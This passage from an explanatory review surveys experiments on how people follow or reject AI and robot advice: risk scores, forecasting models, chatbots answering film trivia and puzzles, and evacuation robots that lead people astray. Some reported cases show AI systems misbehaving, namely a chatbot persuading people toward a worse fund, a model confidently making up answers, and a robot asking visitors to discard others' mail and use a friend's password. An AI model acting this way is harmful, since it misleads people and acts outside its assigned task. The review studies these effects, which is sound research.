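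On the easier aircraft, which participants could identify from what they saw, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These rates are far below the 65% of wrong instructions that students followed in Skitka's flight simulator, partly because they include trials where the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched in 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

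Even those figures appear to include trials in which a person had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. Members of the public probably had more such trials than cadets, because they identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, while cadets identified 77%. If so, the gap between the groups would be wider among people who started with the right answer.

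Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI made the cadets more resistant, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their own analysis gives little support to the AI part of this explanation, because knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once they had accounted for which group people belonged to. Greater skill at the task could instead explain the cadets' resistance. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice either, but five practice trials are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also earned bonus points in a course for participating, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public.

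Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The comparison group from the public hardly distinguished between well-tested and less-tested advisers.

Both groups, however, failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. They say the advice in these trials contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easy trials each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which would give about 524 trials with advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include trials in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. In many of the apparent rejections, the person may already have had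 the right answer.

### Having other information

Some of the best evidence of professionals resisting wrong scores comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, staff who took calls about possible abuse or neglect saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, and decided whether to send an investigator. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and examined what staff had done, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced.

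Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but about 30% of the rest. Staff seem to have chosen well, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could cancel only with a supervisor's approval. Staff still investigated 57% of the families flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged families. Some investigations of families flagged by mistake may have been justified, because the corrected score is only a prediction and the call may have contained worrying information.

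Staff did take the tool into account. Among families whose corrected score was in the mandatory range, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. But staff could still listen to the caller and check the county's records, which held the correct information even when the fault had fed zeros into the score. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who had never worked without a score would do as well.

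The staff may not have noticed that any particular score was wrong. If they decided mainly from the call and the records, they would have departed from the score whenever it did not fit the facts, even without knowing about the fault. Having the checklist did not protect the Greek teachers from the wrong advice, perhaps because they started from the suggested 5 and adjusted it instead of working out a mark from the answers.

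### Advice that fits what people already believe

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their intuitive professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Relying on intuition in this way would help officers reject bad advice when their intuitions were sound, but it would also lead them to reject advice that could have corrected their mistakes.

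Researchers use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In an experiment on evaluating teachers, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The same researchers found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's prediction over contradictory evidence, so testing only for automation bias would not have revealed the problem.

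De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for a racial difference in how hotline staff responded to the risk tool and found none that would have added to existing inequalities. After the tool's introduction, investigations of the highest-risk families rose for both Black and white children, and slightly more for white children. Still, selective adherence is a reason not to rely on professional intuition to catch harmful recommendations, because a recommendation that would harm a member of a stereotyped group may not seem unexpected to the person reading it.

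### Judging first and learning from feedback

The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the physicians saw the AI's label before deciding on treatment. A first judgement gives people something to compare with the advice and makes it obvious when they are about to change their minds. This may be one reason so few cadets followed wrong advice.

Judging first does not make people stubborn in every setting. The ear clinicians also gave their own diagnosis first, but they accepted 79% of the AI diagnoses that contradicted it, and 96% of the diagnoses they accepted were correct. A first judgement also has to be reasonably good to be useful. Members of the public in the aircraft experiment judged first too, but many of them could barely do the task, and they followed wrong advice about twice as often as the cadets. None of these experiments randomly assigned people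 to judge before or after seeing the advice, so they cannot show how much the order itself matters.

Feedback can help people form a good first judgement, depending on what it reveals. After each practice aircraft, the cadets learned whether their identification had been right, so they could tell before any adviser appeared whether they had understood the three features. The public received the same feedback but benefited much less, perhaps because five examples were too few or because they were not trying as hard.

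The physicians received far more feedback, with 60 outcomes, but each one showed only what had happened under the choice they had made, so no single recovery could prove a label wrong. To find the error, they had to keep four running tallies in their heads to track how often patients with each label recovered with and without treatment. Feedback at work is often no better. When hotline staff decide not to investigate a family, no investigator reports back on what a visit would have found, so staff may never learn whether a low score misled them.

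## Advice far from the person's own judgement

Often nothing on the screen can settle a disagreement between a person and an aid, such as when a pathologist and the software give very different estimates of the share of tumour cells. The person then has to judge whether they or the aid is more likely to be wrong.

### When to defer

For a yes-or-no question, probability theory gives an exact rule. Let p be the chance that the person is right and a the chance that the aid is right, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The aid is right and the person wrong with probability a(1 − p), and the reverse happens with probability p(1 − a). Therefore:

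P(aid right | disagreement) = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

If an aid is right 90% of the time, a person who is right 70% of the time will disagree with it on about 34 of every 100 questions. The aid will be right on 27 of those, or 79%, so the person should defer to it. Someone who is right 95% of the time will disagree with the same aid on about 14 questions and should keep their own answer, because the aid will be right on only 4.5 of them, or 32%. In a disagreement, whichever of the two is more accurate overall is more likely to be right, so the person should side with it.

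The relevant p is the person's accuracy on the question at hand, which may differ from their average. A radiologist who is right on 70% of scans overall may be right on 95% of those with a textbook sign, and should trust their own reading of those scans but defer on the rest. To use the rule well, people have to know when they are likely to be right.

Independence matters less than it might seem, because shared mistakes make a disagreement an even better reason to side with the more accurate party. If the 70% person and the 90% aid were both wrong on 8 questions in 100, instead of the 3 that independence implies, they would disagree on 24 questions and the aid would be right on 22 of them.

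The formula also treats a as known, which is a bigger omission because a very strange answer is evidence about the aid itself. Suppose an aid recommends treating a patient and cites a body temperature of 60°C. Suppose 5% of such aids have a fault that reduces their accuracy to chance, while the rest are right 92% of the time, for an overall accuracy of about 90%. If faulty aids cite an impossible reading in one case in five, and working aids in one case in 200, the user should raise the probability of a fault from 5% to 68%. The estimate of a then drops from 0.90 to 0.64. For the person who is right 70% of the time, the chance that the aid is right falls from 79% to 43%, so this person should now reject the recommendation. But only someone who knows that a living patient cannot have a temperature of 60°C could draw that conclusion.

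*Why Do People Give Less Weight to Advice the Further It Is* applies similar reasoning to numerical estimates. A rational person who is unsure how competent an adviser is should give advice less weight the further it lies from their own opinion, because a large gap suggests a poor adviser. This assumes that people know their own competence better than the adviser's. Someone who knew the adviser's ability well but their own poorly could reasonably take the same gap as a sign of their own mistake.

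### How far people move

Yaniv (2005), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion. More knowledgeable people discounted advice more. Using the advice still made people more accurate, though less than it could have.

This discount is a weak safeguard against wild advice. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) had 27 students estimate the distances between European capitals, read an estimate from a supposedly skilled adviser, and answer again. A computer actually produced the advice by moving each student's own estimate up or down by 5% to 75%. When the advice was only 5% away, students kept their first answer about 80% of the time, apparently because they saw no difference worth acting on. The weight they gave the advice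 rose steeply as the gap widened, then slowly declined as it widened further.

The students' estimates nevertheless moved further, in kilometres, the more distant the advice was. For example, someone who goes halfway towards advice 20% above their estimate raises the estimate by 10%, while someone who goes only a third of the way towards advice 150% above it raises the estimate by 50%. When the researchers extended the range to 150% in a later experiment with 39 students, the changes kept growing at a steady rate. If distant advice is wrong, people who discount it may still take on a larger error from it than they would from advice close to their own view.

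Most of these students were probably unsure of the distances. Someone who knew that Paris and Brussels are about 260 kilometres apart would hardly change their answer after seeing an estimate of 650. That would fit Yaniv's finding that knowledgeable people discount advice more.

Schultze and colleagues described their advisers as human. People may rely even more on a number that they believe comes from a machine, which Logg and colleagues call "algorithm appreciation". They found this when people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, forecast the chart positions of songs, or predicted how attractive one person would find another. Everyone in a given task received the same advice, and only the description of its source differed.

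| Task | Weight of advice, described as from an algorithm | Weight of advice, described as from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Chart positions of songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction task. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

In the photograph task, Logg and colleagues found no sign that distance mattered, because participants' first guesses did not predict how much weight they gave the advice. However, this test could easily miss a distance effect, because guesses of 143 and 183 pounds were equally far from the advice of 163.

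Algorithm appreciation weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professionals who regularly make forecasts, who relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

Many decisions have no single correct answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a cautious AI-generated portfolio and could revise their own. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. Of all the employees, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance on average. A short explanation of the recommendation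 made no detectable difference.

The savers therefore kept much of their original plan. But the researchers had assigned the recommendations at random, so chance partly determined how much risk the savers took with their pensions. Their returns relative to risk did not detectably improve.

### Opinions about AI and behaviour

People's opinions of AI advisers are a poor guide to how closely they will follow the advice. In a study described in the University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024), 3,600 Americans imagined receiving stock market advice and were generally less likely to follow it if they knew AI was involved. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, let participants buy stock price forecasts and rewarded them for accuracy. They were willing to pay the most for algorithmic advice and relied on it as heavily as on advice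 from financial experts, although it was no more accurate than the alternatives.

The two studies differ in more than the use of real rewards, so they do not prove that people who distrust AI will follow it when money is at stake. Musso (2023) compared preferences and behaviour more directly and concluded that whether people preferred a human or an AI adviser barely affected how they used the advice, but people with strong preferences made more use of the adviser they preferred.

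A chatbot can also persuade people to choose a plainly worse investment. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants read that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively. The study had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026).

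The bad recommendation would have surprised only people who had already worked out which fund was better. A warning about the bank's motives would not have told anyone else which fund to choose.

An AI adviser that people rate highly does not necessarily change their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, yet donations did not differ between the groups. Participants may already have known roughly how much they wanted to give, or some advisers may have argued for larger gifts and others for smaller ones, so that the effects cancelled out.

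### Losing "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people who don't know an answer still decline to give one when an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. They chose questions that people would find hard and that an AI model would probably answer by making something up. The model they used was wrong almost every time.

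In the first experiment, participants without AI left 36% of the questions unanswered, and participants who could consult the model left 6% unanswered. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers and found rates of 44% and 3%.

The next three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 2, the researchers explained this rule once and asked people how confident they were in each answer. In Study 3, they dropped the confidence ratings and repeated the rule with every question. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

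| Study | Money at stake | Unanswered, no AI | Unanswered, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, some people must have given wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, whether from knowledge or by guessing. In Study 3 without money at stake, wrong answers rose from 40% to 87% of all questions, while unanswered questions fell by 30 points and correct answers by 17. People were also more confident with AI. In Study 2 without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

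Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. In Study 3, participants with money at stake consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those with no money at stake, and got more answers right. They also declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people who had no AI. Based on the averages in Study 3, a participant would lose about 36 cents under the payment rule with access to the AI and 3 cents without it.

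Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was usually wrong, but participants may have believed otherwise. A participant who expected to get 30% of such questions right and the AI to get 80% right would have followed the rule for disagreements by deferring. The error was in the estimate of a, the AI's accuracy. The answers gave people little reason to revise that estimate, because a wrong colour for a cartoon turtle, for example, sounds as plausible as the right one.

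Overestimating the AI is probably only part of the explanation. Offering participants money for correct answers made them consult the AI less and get more answers right, even though it gave them no information about how good the AI was. Some participants presumably had doubts about the AI but didn't bother to act on them when no money was at stake.

The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so the size of the drop in accuracy is weak evidence of what happens in everyday use. Several more advanced models often answered most of the same questions correctly. It is also unknown whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if they had learned from experience that the AI was usually right.

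### Wrong answers that feel right

Few people could have worked out the turtle's colour by thinking harder. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave instead used solvable puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

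In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. For each puzzle, the researchers had randomly instructed it to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

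People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, including puzzles where they did not consult it. They were also more confident overall (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They inferred it mainly from people's answers. But someone who thought about the puzzle and was persuaded by a bad explanation would have given the same answer as someone who copied the AI's answer without thinking.

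The 79.8% also overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, and even without the chatbot, people got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy of about 14 percentage points is a better measure of the harm.

People who asked for help with these puzzles nearly always accepted the correct answer, even though it was surprising. They may have found the explanation convincing once they read it, or they may have been willing to accept any answer. Shaw and Nave did not test advice that was both surprising and wrong, so their results cannot be used to predict how people would respond to it.

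In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, while the other participants rejected 20%. They also followed slightly more of the correct answers, so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

### People who already have an answer

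*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which people committed to an answer before seeing any advice. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School had 440 people play a money-sharing game. After a short conversation, each player decided how much to give the other, predicted how much the other had given, and rated their own confidence. They then saw what they believed was an AI's estimate, which the researchers had set above or below the player's prediction.

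Players were less confident after seeing the conflicting estimate, and confidence fell more among those who rejected it and kept their original prediction. The study had no group without advice, so some of the drop may have come from being asked twice.

Among players whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. This is roughly what the rule for disagreements recommends, since people with a low p have more reason to defer. The rule is of little use to people who cannot tell how likely they are to be right, and confidence made less difference to whether players moved when it was a poor guide to their accuracy.

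AI advice lowered confidence in this game, but more than doubled it in the film quiz. This is probably because every player had already written down a prediction that the advice could contradict, while many people in the quiz had no answer in mind. Schultze and colleagues' first experiment fits this explanation. Students became more confident when advice was close to their own estimate, but not when it differed by more than about 35 to 40%.

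Surprise protects people from wrong advice only if they already have some expectation about the answer. Someone who has never seen *Momo* wouldn't find any colour for the turtle unexpected, so a wrong answer gives them no reason to doubt the AI. This conclusion rests on comparing studies with different tasks and kinds of advice.

Having an expectation also protects people only partly. The pension savers had made their own plans but still moved towards whichever portfolio they saw. An expectation can also make people less accurate, because those who have formed an opinion tend to make too little use of good advice. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked people to estimate the calories in foods using other people's opinions. Participants who could not form their own estimate first were more accurate than those who could. Requiring people to answer before they see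 an AI's advice could therefore protect them when the AI is wrong but make them less accurate when it is right.

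## Advice from a system that has just been seen to fail

A person with no idea of the right answer can still judge a system by its record. In forecasting experiments, many people abandoned an algorithm after seeing its mistakes, even though it forecast more accurately than they did. But in simulated evacuations, most people followed a guide robot that had lost its way minutes earlier.

### Abandoning the better forecaster

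Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments for their 2015 paper on algorithm aversion. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how successful real business students had been, using the same application details as a statistical model. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, to make 15 forecasts and see the results, to do both, or to skip this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own forecasts for ten more students.

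People who had seen the model perform were significantly less likely to choose it. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts, although those mistakes were larger than the model's. The same pattern appeared when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. It also appeared when they chose between the model and another participant's forecasts, so pride in their own judgement cannot be the whole explanation.

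Choosing the model paid better on average in every experiment. In the airline task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Of the 741 people across the five experiments who saw both the model's and a person's forecasts, 83% saw the model do better.

Many participants started with unrealistic expectations. In the largest experiment, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. People who had seen it perform were right to lose confidence, though their estimate of about 15 was still too high.

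After choosing which forecaster to bet on, people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own estimated that the model missed by 6.5 ranks on average and that their own forecasts missed by 8.3. Many had bet on themselves, even though the group on average believed the model was more accurate. Across the experiments, most people chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. Those who were equally confident in both mostly chose the human.

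The effect can be modest. Of the 795 people in the same experiment who thought the model would make more perfect predictions than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Dietvorst and colleagues ran this experiment to repeat a smaller one, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. In the smaller experiment, people who had watched the model beat them were not significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, but in the larger one they were.

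### Letting people change the output

The choice in these experiments was all or nothing, which may itself have put people off. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict school students' maths test results. They told everyone the model's forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

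People used only part of their freedom to change the model's forecasts. Those who could adjust them by 10 percentiles moved them by less than 5 on average, and those who could overrule 10 forecasts changed between 8 and 9. In a later experiment, how much people were allowed to adjust the forecasts did not affect their willingness to use the model.

Another group in the maths experiment saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as much as they liked, without having to choose in advance whether to rely on it. Their own forecasts differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with about 19 for people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts. This group stayed fairly close to the model, even though most people given the choice would not commit in advance to a model they couldn't alter.

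The people in the maths experiment had only read about the model's errors. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues gave people feedback on the forecasts. Those who could adjust the forecasts kept more confidence in the model after it erred and were more willing to go on using it. This helps when the model is worth using, but a token amount of control might also keep people using a bad one.

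### How trust falls and recovers

Engineering psychologists had studied the loss of trust well before this work on forecasting. In 1992, Lee and Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated juice pasteurisation plant with pumps that sometimes failed, and rated their trust in the system after each run. Trust fell after a fault and then recovered gradually. Lee and Moray modelled this with an equation that, in simplified form, is:

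trust now = φ × trust before + a × performance − b × fault

The number φ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the previous level of trust carries over. If φ is 0.7 and a fault lowers trust by 20 points, trust will still be 14 points below its usual level after the next run, about 10 after the second, and about 7 after the third, even if nothing else goes wrong. In a second paper two years later, Lee and Moray found that operators tended to use the automatic controls when they trusted them more than they trusted their own ability. Dietvorst and colleagues' finding about confidence fits this well.

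How much trust people lose also depends on the kind of mistake. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for targets with an automated aid. People whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials than people whose aid failed only on difficult ones. They presumably reasoned that an aid that misses something obvious won't be much use on anything hard. But machines often fail at things people find easy and do well at things people find difficult, so this inference is less reliable for a machine than for a human colleague.

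Explaining why a system might err can prevent some of the loss of trust when it does. Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2003 that students looking for a camouflaged soldier in photographs came to distrust even a reliable aid after seeing it err, unless the researchers had told them why it might do so. But students who had the explanation also relied more on the aid when trust in it was unwarranted.

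Apologies can restore trust in a robot that has just made a mistake. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* describes simulated evacuations in which a robot took a roundabout route and then apologised, promised to be a better guide next time, or gave a reason to follow it, such as "The other exit is blocked." These messages did not make the robot a better guide, but they restored trust when it gave them while asking people to follow it again. They did not restore trust when it gave them straight after the mistake.

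### A robot in a smoke-filled building

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a physical robot that had just guided them badly. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room at Georgia Tech. In the main experiment, it took an efficient route for 13 of the 26 volunteers and a roundabout one for the other 13. On the roundabout route, the robot went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice, according to *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), an account by the university's research institute, GTRI. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and the volunteers did not know the study's real purpose.

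While each volunteer completed a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The volunteer then opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, although the doorway they had come in through was marked with exit signs.

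The result rests on only 13 people who had seen the robot fail. If 80% of people would follow a robot they had seen fail, all 13 would still do so about one time in 18. Everyone also followed the reliable robot, so the experiment could not have detected a small loss of trust.

The researchers then tested worse robot failures on 16 more people. In one of these studies, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reports that two squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the marked exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

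Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot's instructions, 2 waited with it and 3 used the marked exit. Subtracting the people in the main experiment and the dark room leaves ten, nine of whom must have followed the robot. Wagner's slides divide these ten between a "broken" robot and an "immobilized" one. GTRI says an experimenter had told several of the volunteers that the robot had broken down.

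The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. In their 2016 paper, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes, they worry that people seemed willing to believe in the robot's stated purpose even after seeing it make mistakes. People may have given more weight to the label on the robot's side than to its recent performance.

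The volunteers may have had less worrying reasons for following the robot. Gizmodo points out that they may have assumed it knew where the fire was and was directing them away from it. A marked exit is not always the safest one, and nobody could see from the conference room whether the robot was wrong. Wagner also reports that volunteers rated the emergency low on realism and that few of them noticed the exit sign. Some may therefore have shown a demand effect, complying because they thought the experiment called for it. They had already followed the same robot at the researchers' request at the start of the session.

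### Towards fire and gunfire

A newer experiment from the University of California, Merced, addresses some of these objections. The Korean news article *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명* (Hong, 2026) reports that about 300 students wore virtual-reality headsets and entered a copy of the laboratory that included even the red stapler on the desk. In the fire scenario, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater supplied warmth. In the shooting scenario, students heard recordings of screams and breaking glass.

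Before the emergency, the robot took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes. It then announced an emergency and told the students to follow it. According to Hong, 59% followed it past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunfire. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) also reports that nearly three in five did so.

Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) described an earlier version of the method in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. During the tour, before anything went wrong, the robot told people they could leave by any exit and had them lead the way out of a building by one they chose. It later led them away from clearly marked exits. People who followed it could not easily have thought that the rules required them to.

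When the robot shut down in the Merced experiment, every student immediately fled to safety or hid. This suggests that they took the danger seriously, could act without a guide, and had not followed the robot only because they couldn't think of anything else to do.

Students were more likely to follow a humanoid robot (69%) than a non-humanoid one (49%). If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on this 20-point gap would be roughly 11 points. Students who generally liked robots were also more likely to follow. The researchers think extreme stress narrows people's attention and makes them want to stay close to others, which becomes dangerous when they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion.

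A human appearance does not always make people more forgiving, though. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that people became more suspicious of a humanoid robot that made errors, especially an expressive one. This doesn't directly contradict the Merced result, because people can be suspicious of a robot and still follow it.

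Every participant in the 2022 study encountered the two navigation errors. There was no comparison group whose robot had made none, so the 59% figure doesn't show whether the errors made students less likely to follow the robot, or by how much. About two in five students refused to follow it, whereas everyone in the smoke-filled building followed the robot.

### Why the results differ

Some of the same researchers had also seen people stop relying on a robot. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people online to find their way out of two virtual mazes, choosing before each one whether to have a robot guide them. In the first maze, the robot went straight to the exit, wandered for 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in the wrong place. In one version of the experiment, people could lose a bonus of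 up to a dollar if they were slow. In the other, they had 60 seconds to "survive" an emergency.

The maze figures below cover people who had used the robot in the first maze, and show how many chose it again.

| Experiment | When people decided | After good guidance | After bad guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, bonus at stake | Before entering | 83% (25 of 30) | 70% (42 of 60) |
| Maze, simulated emergency | Before entering | 97% (29 of 30) | 52% (31 of 60) |
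| Smoke-filled building | As the robot pointed the way | 100% (13 of 13) | 100% (13 of 13) |
| Virtual fire or shooting | As the robot led the way | Not tested | 59% (of about 300) |

In the emergency maze, leaving the robot was a sensible response to its failure. Someone who had no idea how reliable the robot was, and regarded every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, would conclude after one failure that it had a one in three chance of succeeding next time. The instructions said that about half of people survived without a robot, so going alone gave participants a better chance. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also gave up on a model after seeing it err, but only their decision counts as algorithm aversion, because the model was still better than the alternative.

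Not everyone who kept using the failed robot trusted it. In the bonus maze, half of these 42 people said they were curious or thought it would do better this time. Others thought it was still better than no help, or had not realised that it had done badly. Robinette and colleagues found that reported trust fell by 53% after bad guidance in this version, even though most people kept using the robot. People would probably be less willing to follow a robot out of curiosity in a real fire, so simulations may overestimate how often people would follow one.

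The results probably differ partly because people in the maze and forecasting experiments chose in advance whether to use a tool. They had time to think about its record, and the screen presented going without it as an equal option. In the building, the robot was already giving directions. To ignore it, people had to leave their guide in the middle of an alarm and make a new plan. A milder version of this difference appeared in the maths forecasts, where few people would commit to the model beforehand but those who saw its answers stayed close to them.

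Time pressure probably adds to the effect, because someone in a hurry has less chance to recall an earlier failure or look for another way out. The emergency maze also had a countdown, but people chose before it started, so the experiment provides little evidence about choices made under pressure. The use of virtual buildings probably doesn't explain the effect. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a matched comparison in which people's choice of exit and their trust in the robot were very similar in a real building and in virtual reality.

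People also need to notice an alternative at the right moment. Few of the volunteers in the smoke-filled building noticed the exit sign. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) mentions other simulations in which people often followed a crowd instead of the robot. A crowd heading the other way is easy to notice and, like the robot, reassures people that they are not alone. The Merced students had marked exits nearby but reliably used them only after the robot stopped giving directions.

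A failure may count for less if it happened in a different task. The maze robot failed to find an exit and then offered to find another one. The robot at Georgia Tech failed on the way to a meeting and then gave directions in a fire, so people could have assumed its emergency functions still worked. When it made an obvious mistake during the emergency by pointing to the dark room, only two of six people followed its directions. But the dark room was visibly a bad place to go, so the other four may have been reacting to what they saw and not to the robot's record.

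The life-support simulator tests the effect of failure within one task more cleanly, because the wrong diagnosis was no more obviously wrong for one group than for the other. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had already seen it fail. These students decided with the recommendation in front of them, as people did in the evacuations, so a recent failure can protect people from bad advice even when they haven't chosen the tool in advance. But unlike the people in the evacuations, the students could open readings to check the aid, and they didn't face smoke in the corridor.

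## Requests outside the system's job

The evacuation robots gave bad directions, but guiding people was their job. A household robot that tells a visitor to throw away someone else's unopened post produces an out-of-scope output, which is a recommendation, request or action outside the task the system was given. The request makes no factual claim to check, so the visitor can only notice that it is a strange thing for the robot to ask.

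### Lunch at a friend's house

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, tested such requests in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time, supposedly to prepare and eat lunch with a friend, but the friend was out and a robot assistant was there instead. The robot worked properly for some visitors, while for the others it carried out one of their selections wrongly and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

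The robot then made four requests. It asked the visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. Finally, it gave the visitor the password to the friend's account.

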